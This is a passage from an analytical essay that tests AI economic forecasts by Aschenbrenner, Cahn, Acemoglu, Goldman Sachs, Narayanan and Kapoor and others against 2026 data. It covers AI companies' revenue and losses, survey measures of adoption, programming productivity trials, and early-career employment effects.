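Copilot also provides a direct test of Aschenbrenner's best-known illustration. He asked whether a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers would pay $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would produce $140 billion a year. By July 2026 Microsoft had sold 30 million Copilot seats at a list price of $30 a month, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Azure Revenue Surpasses $100 Billion for the First Time* reported. At full price, those seats would bring in about $11 billion a year, one thirteenth of his figure. He overestimated both how many office workers would have the add-on and how much employers would pay for it.

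If any company counts, Anthropic came closest, with about 55% of the target at midyear. Its growth surprised its own managers, who in December 2025 expected a run rate of around $26 billion in 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Quarterly revenue growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 132% in the first and 144% in the second, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. Another 47% rise would bring fourth-quarter revenue to about $25 billion, or about $100 billion a year. Anthropic might therefore still meet the looser "~2026" deadline, though it isn't the kind of company Aschenbrenner named.

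The target is easy to reach if the whole industry counts, but adding up every company's revenue counts some spending twice. Suppose a bank pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic spends $60 of it on renting Amazon's chips. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and Amazon records at least $60, for a total of at least $160, although the bank spent only $100. The two leading start-ups also count such sales differently. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of them, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out.

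Adding up only OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue avoids most of this problem. Their combined annualized revenue was about $84 billion in mid-2026, and they earned $27 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $108 billion a year. The industry reached Aschenbrenner's number at about the right time, but his forecast was much stronger, because he expected a single company to earn that much.

### Redoing Cahn's calculation

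Cahn's $600 billion was the revenue the industry needed. He estimated the shortfall at about $500 billion, even after making generous assumptions about what big technology companies might earn from AI.

Cahn had estimated the cost of data centres from Nvidia's sales, but for 2026 an estimate of actual spending can replace that figure. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will probably invest about $550 billion in AI this year, so at Cahn's 50% margin they would need $1.1 trillion in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales are about a tenth of that. Even if all other companies together sold as much AI as these two, revenue would fall nearly $900 billion short.

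Revenue has grown much faster than the amount required, though the gap in dollars has widened. In early 2024, OpenAI's $2 billion and the $5 billion that one estimate gave for Microsoft's AI sales together came to little more than 1% of the $600 billion that Cahn said was required. The share is now a tenth. The gap will eventually close if that share keeps rising, but not if sales growth slows before spending does.

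The calculation may overstate the problem for two reasons. Chips can earn money for several years, so revenue doesn't have to cover their cost in the year a company buys them. Meta and Google also use many of their chips to choose advertisements and improve their existing services, and the money they make this way doesn't appear as AI revenue. But long-lived chips help only if customers keep paying enough to use them. Newer chips and cheaper models may push prices down before the older chips have earned back their cost.

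Anthropic's contracts leave it exposed to this risk. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The commitments run until 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reported that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contracts, and that two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Customers could leave much faster than Anthropic could cut its costs. Cahn warned about this kind of mismatch, which fast growth has so far hidden but not removed.

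### Was AI too expensive for what it could do?

Covello argued that because companies were going to spend about $1 trillion on AI in the coming years, it had to solve very complex problems to earn an adequate return, and that it wasn't built to do that. He contrasted it with the early internet, which was cheap enough from the start that an online bookseller could undercut a shop even with the clumsy technology of the 1990s. AI, in his view, was very expensive technology replacing low-paid work. He also doubted that its costs would fall far enough, partly because Nvidia had so little competition.

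Programming is the clearest counterexample. It is complex, well-paid work, and demand for coding tools drove much of the growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. By September 2026, more than 1,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in revenue over 12 months, and existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Businesses rarely increase their spending that quickly on something they consider useless. Some may still be experimenting, though, and higher spending doesn't mean the tools made them more profitable.

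Some of the demand may also be less durable than it looks. Other developers buy answers from Claude to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation but hasn't disclosed how much revenue it brings in.

Covello was more clearly wrong about costs. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Prices for the newest models haven't fallen nearly as far, because developers keep replacing them with better ones, and models that reason for longer use more tokens per question. But any given level of ability has become much cheaper to buy. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, for routine work such as processing invoices, at half the price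 of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Cheaper AI is good for customers but makes it harder for developers to profit. If a company halves its price, it must sell twice as much to earn the same revenue. This reasoning was behind two of Marcus's forecasts from March 2024, that price wars would break out that year and that seven to ten AI companies would share modest profits. The price wars came quickly. In May 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reported that OpenAI was still cutting prices in late 2026 to win business customers from Anthropic.

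Marcus's forecast of modest profits was too optimistic for the leading start-ups. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of almost $3 billion in 2024 on revenue of $386 million. Nvidia, which sold the chips, made the large profits. Competition among the developers kept their prices down, as Marcus expected, but it also led them to buy more chips.

### Revenue without profit

Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have diverged. Anthropic's operating loss fell from almost $8 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 to $1.76 in 2025 and 4 cents in the first half of 2026, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. In the third quarter it lost $567 million, mainly because it had to buy $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones. Computing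 cost about $10 billion that quarter, against revenue of $17 billion.

Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that involved no cash. Investors held notes they could convert into Anthropic shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss. That part of the loss has almost nothing to do with whether selling AI is profitable.

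OpenAI earned $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 in three months, but its total loss rose. These figures exclude $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's cash burn could be higher or lower than its operating loss, because pay in shares uses no cash, while a company may pay for equipment years before the full cost appears in its accounts.

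Some of the money is also circular. In late 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying tens of billions of dollars of capacity on Azure, much of which runs on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft's investment can therefore come back to it as cloud revenue. Such deals make cloud sales a poor measure of what the public will pay for AI, but they distort Anthropic's own revenue much less, because other businesses pay for Claude. The deals aren't necessarily improper, since a supplier may have good reason to finance a fast-growing customer.

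Microsoft's cloud contracts suggest that some demand comes from outside this circle. By June 2026 customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of future services, and Microsoft attributed the whole $51 billion increase over the previous quarter to customers other than the leading model developers. By September the total had stopped growing, at $677 billion.

Aschenbrenner thought companies would keep investing as long as each tenfold increase in spending earned enough to justify the next. His confidence in demand has held up well. So far, though, revenue has not paid for the expansion as he expected it to, and the start-ups still depend on outside money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Cahn's doubts about investors' returns remain reasonable because of this dependence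 on outside money. Covello's doubts about whether AI could do valuable work have held up much less well.

### Verdicts on revenue

| Claim | Verdict on 4 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: a big technology company has a $100 billion AI run rate by mid-2026 | Wrong, or partly right at best | Microsoft probably had about half; the companies don't publish exact figures |
| The same forecast, if any company counts | Partly right by mid-2026; not yet due for "~2026" | Anthropic had about $55 billion at midyear and was still growing quickly |
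| The same forecast, for the whole industry | Right | OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about $84 billion, within a quarter of the target |
| Cahn: AI revenue falls far short of what the spending requires | Right so far | The gap has grown, though revenue covers a larger share of the requirement |
| Cahn: many investors will lose money | Cannot be scored | He gave no date |
| Covello: AI can't solve problems complex enough to justify its cost | Wrong about complex work; cannot be scored on returns | Customers pay heavily for programming, but most of the investment has yet to pay off |
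| Marcus: price wars in 2024 | Right | Developers cut prices that year and have continued to do so |
| Marcus: modest profits in 2024, split among seven to ten companies | Partly right | Competition held profits down, but the leading start-ups made large losses |

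## How quickly did people and firms adopt AI?

By early 2026 most American adults had used generative AI, but fewer than half of workers used it in their jobs and only a small minority did so every day. The normal-technology camp had expected slow adoption. Aschenbrenner had also expected adoption to be slow, at least until a better kind of agent arrived. Most adoption figures therefore can't show which of them was right.

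### What each camp expected

In August 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor listed five problems that developers had to solve before AI products would succeed with consumers: cost, reliability, privacy, security and the user interface (*AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, AI as Normal Technology). Reliability was the hardest to fix with a better model. An AI travel agent that books the right destination 90% of the time is capable but useless, and the techniques that got it to 90% probably won't get it to 100%. Even after developers solved all five problems, Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to need "a decade or more rather than a year or two" to change their workflows and train their staff.

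Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected the longest delays where mistakes do serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe their earlier review of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are hard to test for safety. For example, Epic's sepsis tool did well in testing because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that wouldn't be available in time to help a patient.

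In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected the economic value of AI to jump after a delay, in what he called a "sonic boom", because firms might still be fitting earlier models into their work when the drop-in remote worker arrived. He also conceded that regulation or public choice could easily slow AI in medicine and law.

### Why adoption figures disagree

Estimates of American adoption at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared three surveys:

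| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, December 2025 | Firms, all counted equally | 18% use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individual workers | 41% use generative AI at work |
| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Firms, weighted by number of employees | 54% use language models; 78% use some form of AI |

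All of these can be correct at once. For example, a town might have nine shops that employ five people each and one factory that employs 455. If only the factory uses AI, and only a fifth of its workers use it, then 10% of the town's firms use AI, 91% of the town's workers have an employer that uses AI, and 18% use AI themselves. Similarly, American firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of the country's firms but employ 56% of its workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

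Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting firms by employment raises the share in the Census Bureau's data from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census survey may think only substantial use counts. The Atlanta Fed surveys senior executives, who may know more about what their firms do but may also feel pressure to claim that they use AI.

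Reported adoption also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions". A factory that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. When the wording changed, reported use in manufacturing rose from less than 5% to about 12%.

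The survey therefore has two separate series. On the old question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. On the new one, it rose from about 18% to about 22% in July 2026. Joining the two series in a chart would wrongly show adoption nearly doubling within weeks. Firms have also predicted their own AI use well. Their plans in the winter of 2025–26 implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and their plans at the start of 2025 had also been about right.

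Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that the United States leads Europe in AI adoption in surveys of workers but trails it in surveys of firms.

### Many users, light use

The Real-Time Population Survey questions about 5,000 working-age Americans every quarter. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, reported that 54.6% of adults under 65 used generative AI for any purpose, up 10 percentage points in a year. By May 2026 the figure for personal or work use was 62%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

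Use at work was lower but growing at a similar pace. It rose from 31% of workers to 41% in the year to November 2025, and economists at the St. Louis Fed put it at 43% in January 2026, as TechInformed reported. Only 12% of workers had used it every day in the week before the November survey. If each of them used AI for two hours of an eight-hour day, that would be 3% of all work hours. Less frequent users would add to that, but the total would probably still be small. The survey's estimate of the share of work hours spent using AI in August 2024 was between 0.5% and 3.5%.

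Later waves also covered particular tasks. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did and which of those AI helped with. Across four waves, the last in May 2026, they found that adoption was "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but use exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six and in no single task.

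Researchers have scored occupations by how well AI should suit them. Bick and colleagues found that these scores explained 5% to 53% of the differences in actual use, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than expected from their scores, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or weaker technical skills. People with a lot of autonomy used it more. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that much of what holds back adoption lies outside the model. But workers who used AI for one task tended to start using it for others, so use may grow as they gain experience, even if the models don't improve.

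AI companies' conversation records are a poor substitute for surveying workers. Automatic classifiers label more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, a task that belongs to occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. The classifiers have the text but usually not the user's job, so they can't distinguish a lawyer revising a contract from an editor.

Firms use AI narrowly too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Very large firms in information, professional services and finance were much more likely to use AI, and 50–60% of them did. But in a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment, according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public,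 not so much*. The benefits may take time to appear, or many firms may use AI too little to notice any.

Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that adoption felt "sort of surprisingly slow" given what was possible, according to The Indian Express. The same article cited a Gallup poll in which the share of employees whose workplace had integrated AI stayed at 38% in the last quarter of 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey, by contrast, had just recorded its fastest quarterly growth in AI use at work. Both findings could be true if employees were taking up AI faster than their employers were integrating it.

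### Was it faster than the PC?

Generative AI adoption was fast compared with that of personal computers (PCs) and the internet. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, while PCs took three years to reach 20%. The first results from the Real-Time Population Survey also showed generative AI spreading faster than the internet had. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concluded that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

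Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these comparisons ignore price and hours of use. A household had to buy an expensive PC and then probably used it for more than an occasional question, whereas ChatGPT is free to try. They argued that, measured by hours of use, generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC. They were right about hours, but their point about price is weaker, because rapid adoption is real even when a low price helps cause it.

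At work the two technologies look much more alike. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* describes generative AI as spreading about as rapidly as PCs did in the 1980s. This is consistent with the normal-technology camp's view, since the PC is one of the technologies it has in mind. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians published in November, went further and called generative AI's adoption so normal that it was boring.

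### Radiology and programming

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. He compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides, quotes his advice that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton's forecast predates those of either camp, but its deadline passed in 2021, so radiology offers a longer record than most fields.

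Developers produced AI tools for radiology faster than doctors adopted them. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 such products. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents used AI, up from 20% in 2018. Hospitals also kept hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 in 2025, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

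Narayanan suggests that radiologists remain in demand because a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He concedes a lot to Hinton by not attributing this demand to any known ability in which radiologists outperform AI. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, perform procedures and answer for mistakes, none of which scan-reading software does.

Other doctors also used AI more for routine tasks than for consequential ones. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority used AI, but that included software for transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023. These figures show that adoption started slowly, but they predate the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026 and so don't show how doctors work now.

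By contrast, Bick and colleagues found computer-related jobs among those with the highest rates of AI use, and coding tools brought in much of the revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI. A programmer can test code before anyone depends on it, already keeps the work in files that a model can read, and can often try a new tool without needing permission.

The rapid adoption of coding agents is consistent with both forecasts. They are the closest thing yet to the AI remote worker Aschenbrenner predicted, and they spread without years of reorganisation beforehand. But Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect rapid adoption in a field where errors are easy to catch. A better test would be how quickly an equally capable agent spread in a field with licences and malpractice suits. If hospitals adopted one as quickly as software companies adopted coding agents, that would seriously weaken the slow-diffusion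 argument.

### Is slow diffusion a testable claim?

Narayanan and Kapoor often respond to impressive user counts that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they argue that what matters is how many people use it, for how long and for what.

They offered reasoning models as an example. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. That figure covered only free users; among paying users it was less than 7%, according to O'Reilly. In both groups, access alone led to little use. Use rose sharply in August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing automatically whether to reason, so users didn't need to learn anything or change their habits. In this case a better product removed the barrier almost at once, which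 is what Aschenbrenner expected to happen on a much larger scale.

Their argument about ChatGPT's growth was less convincing. They criticised a popular chart that showed it reaching 100 million users in two months, saying the chart captured only curious early adopters, and added that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million. But in October 2025, a month after they wrote this, OpenAI announced 800 million weekly users. That count refutes the suggestion that ChatGPT was running out of new users, though it doesn't measure diffusion in their sense, because a weekly user may ask only one question.

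This reply could explain away any evidence, because low use of AI would count as slow diffusion and high use could be dismissed as shallow or limited to mundane tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they describe it as a very weak claim. Its core idea, which no survey could refute, is that AI affects society when people use it rather than when someone invents it.

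The timescale of "a decade or more", by contrast, is a real prediction, and progress against it can be measured using their own three questions. The prediction would have looked much weaker if, for example, the share of doctors who consult AI about diagnoses had risen from 11% to 60% in two years, or if the share of work hours involving AI had passed a quarter by 2026. Naming such thresholds in advance would have made the prediction easier to test.

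In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. This condition could make the framework harder to test, although he and Kapoor had already accepted, in their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, that strong AGI within a decade would defeat it. Aschenbrenner's forecast has a similar weakness, because testing it requires everyone to agree that a model has met his description of a drop-in worker.

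### Verdicts on adoption

| Claim | Verdict on 4 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor: organisations will not integrate AI within "a year or two" | Right | Two years later, most firms didn't use AI, and those that did mostly used it narrowly |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: integration will take "a decade or more" | Not yet due | The decade ends in August 2034 |
| Aschenbrenner: models that precede the remote worker need laborious integration | Right | Use is wide but shallow, though the other camp expected this too |
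| Aschenbrenner: a drop-in remote worker makes integration easy and value jumps | Not yet due | No such worker exists; coding agents are encouraging but work in an unusually easy field |
| Hinton, 2016: AI outperforms radiologists within five years | Wrong | He has conceded the timing, and hospitals still need radiologists |

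## Did productivity and jobs change as predicted?

By late 2026 AI had sped up a good deal of programming work, but nobody had shown that it had raised productivity or cut employment across the whole American economy. Shallow adoption should produce roughly this pattern. Economists' best-known forecasts run into the 2030s, so the new data can't settle their argument, but it can test some of the forecasts' assumptions.

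### A small forecast and a large one

Acemoglu built his estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* on a result called Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, a saving on some of an economy's tasks raises total productivity by the size of the saving times those tasks' share of the economy. If AI cut the cost of a tenth of all work by a fifth, productivity would rise by about 2%. Acemoglu's own figures were much smaller:

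| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Tasks affected (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour for those tasks | 27% |
| Labour's share of their cost | About 53.5% |
| Saving on total cost (27% × 53.5%) | 14.4% |
| Gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

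He took the profitable share from a study of computer vision, not of language models. The 27% is the average result of two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support. He thought that even 0.66% might be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn.

In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs had estimated a far larger effect in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They wrote that generative AI could raise annual growth in American labour productivity (output per hour worked) by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years. They assumed that AI could automate a quarter of all work tasks. In their baseline, AI replaces 7% of workers, most of whom find slightly less productive jobs, and another 63% keep their jobs and get more done. They based the gains for this second group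 on studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where productivity grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. Companies that adopt a technology early may have been improving faster anyway, so that figure could be too high.

The two forecasts use different measures of productivity. Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment, but total factor productivity (TFP) excludes that effect. If investment keeps pace, a TFP gain of 0.66% raises output per hour by about 1.2%. Goldman's boost would raise it by about 16%, roughly 13 times as much.

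Most of that gap comes from the share of tasks. With Goldman's 25% in place of 4.6%, Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of 3.6% and a rise in output per hour of about 7%. The two sides disagree mainly about how many tasks companies would find worth automating within a decade. Their estimates of what AI could do are close, since Acemoglu thought it could affect a fifth of tasks and Goldman a quarter. Covello's experience at Goldman supported Acemoglu. In June 2024 he said that AI could update historical data in his team's company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

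In the same Goldman report, Briggs (2024) replied that costs would fall rapidly, so automation would eventually go far beyond 4.6% of tasks. He also objected that Acemoglu had left out new kinds of work. About 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and Briggs expected AI to create new occupations too. This omission accounts for much of the remaining difference between their forecasts.

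The ten-year period in Goldman Sachs's forecast starts only when about half of businesses have adopted AI. Electric motors and personal computers took about 20 years to reach that point. Whether AI had reached it by mid-2026 depends on the adoption survey used. Goldman also published a much more modest near-term forecast, in which AI begins to affect American GDP measurably in 2027 and adds 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034.

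### Does AI make programmers faster?

The best evidence on individual tasks comes from programming, because researchers have run trials there that randomly assign who may use AI. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI features cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

A year later, METR got the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks from those projects. With AI, the programmers took 19% longer. They had expected to take 24% less time, and even afterwards they believed they had taken 20% less. This is a reason to be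 suspicious of productivity estimates that rely on asking workers.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30–50% of them said they had withheld tasks from the study that they didn't want to do unaided. AI probably helped most on those tasks. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, and trials of this kind are becoming harder to run.

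### From faster coding to finished products

Short trials can't measure what a company's whole staff produces over months, which is what the company cares about. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests, which are code changes the company has accepted. The average developer's monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

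That raw figure also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Their preferred estimate was a 1.46-fold rise at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods compared new users only with people who had not yet started. These gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use. But developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact effect is uncertain.

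The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the extra code doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, although that measure can miss defects that appear later.

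The age of the code may help explain METR's first result. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. METR's volunteers worked on mature projects they knew well. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

This company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools and was unusually keen on them, so most other companies will probably gain less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Suppose that coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. If the other 64% takes as long as before, a company can release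 only 30% more software. Testing, approval and deciding what to build then limit how quickly it can release more, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Fewer companies have measured gains outside programming. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful effect of AI on productivity in the economy as a whole, Fortune reported in March 2026. Companies that had measured AI's effect on particular tasks, such as customer support, reported a median gain of about 30%. But only 10% of S&P 500 managements had measured it for specific uses, and they may have picked the uses that worked best.

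### Putting newer figures into Acemoglu's formula

These results suggest that Acemoglu's 27% saving on labour was about right for the tasks where AI helps. He and colleagues' preferred estimate, 46% more output with the same staff, means about 32% less labour per change. Goldman's median gain of 30% means about 23% less labour. If anything, these figures are too favourable to AI, because programming and customer support suit it unusually well.

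The share of exposed tasks may be too low. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimated that 40% of American labour income is potentially exposed, nearly twice Acemoglu's figure. The 23% of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate looks even more doubtful, because the price of using a model of any given ability has fallen so far. In He and colleagues' study, spending on the main AI tool reached $856 per developer a month in April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. That is a steep rise, but it is still small next to an engineer's salary. No comparable study has established the profitable share for language models across the economy, so the 50% in this table is only an illustration:

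| Assumptions | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own figures | 0.66% |
| 40% of work exposed, 23% of it profitable to automate | 1.3% |
| 40% of work exposed, 50% of it profitable to automate | 2.9% |

If investment kept pace, the largest of these gains would add about half a point a year to the growth of output per hour, a third of the 1.5 points Goldman forecast. So 0.66% looks low as a ceiling, but reaching Goldman's figure would take much more than doing today's tasks at lower cost. AI would also have to create valuable new work or speed up discovery, and there is little evidence on either from coding.

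### Why the national figures can't settle it

American output per hour grew at an annualized 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

That 0.7-point improvement is about half of what Goldman predicted, but AI doesn't explain its timing well. ChatGPT did not exist for the first three of those seven years. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish news report, cites revised government figures showing productivity growth of 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Growth slowed while models were improving quickly and more people were using them at work.

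Data-centre construction makes the productivity figures harder to interpret. GDP includes a new data centre when a company builds it, whether or not the AI inside ever earns money. Expensive chips take few hours of American labour to install, so a building boom can raise output per hour by itself. The effect is smaller than the spending totals suggest, because many of the chips and servers come from abroad and GDP excludes imports. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) said the AI spending boom had probably contributed to American productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025, which reached an annualized 4.9%.

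Employers' reluctance to hire has a similar effect, because output per hour rises when companies expand without taking on staff, even if nobody has better tools. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annualized 3.7% while hours worked grew by only 0.1%. The Business Times reported that employers had added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024. Economists blamed trade and immigration policies, which had reduced both the demand for workers and the supply. They also said that companies investing heavily in AI were unsure how many people they would need. That uncertainty might hold down hiring before AI does any of the work.

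Early productivity figures can also understate the eventual gain, because a company that spends staff time redesigning its work around AI produces less in the meantime.

The effect Acemoglu predicted is also too small to see in these statistics, at less than 0.07% a year even at its upper limit. In November, government statisticians revised annualized productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. That raised the level of productivity by about 0.17%, more than two years of his maximum gain. An extra 1.5 points a year for a decade would be much easier to detect.

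### Is AI taking young workers' jobs?

The strongest evidence that AI has affected employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. The original 2025 paper had put this gap at 13%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

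The gap would be 19% if employment grew by 10% in less exposed occupations and fell by 11% in exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Much of the gap could come from companies hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm over the same months to separate the effect of AI from the company's other troubles. If a software company cuts all its staff equally, the comparison shows no effect of AI. The comparison can still mislead if something else affects only the jobs exposed to AI. For example, a bank might stop hiring junior programmers because loans for new projects have become expensive, but keep hiring cashiers.

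Critics made this kind of objection as soon as the first version appeared. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to a June 2026 article in Fortune. The timing gives them some support. According to a brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March of that year, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November, so AI can't explain any fall in hiring that began before companies had it.

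The shift to remote work is another possible cause. Most of the office jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Beginners learn a lot from the colleagues sitting near them, so employers with remote teams may prefer people who already know the job. This would hurt young workers in exposed occupations even if AI were useless. It would also explain why experienced workers in the same occupations weren't hurt, which higher interest rates alone would not.

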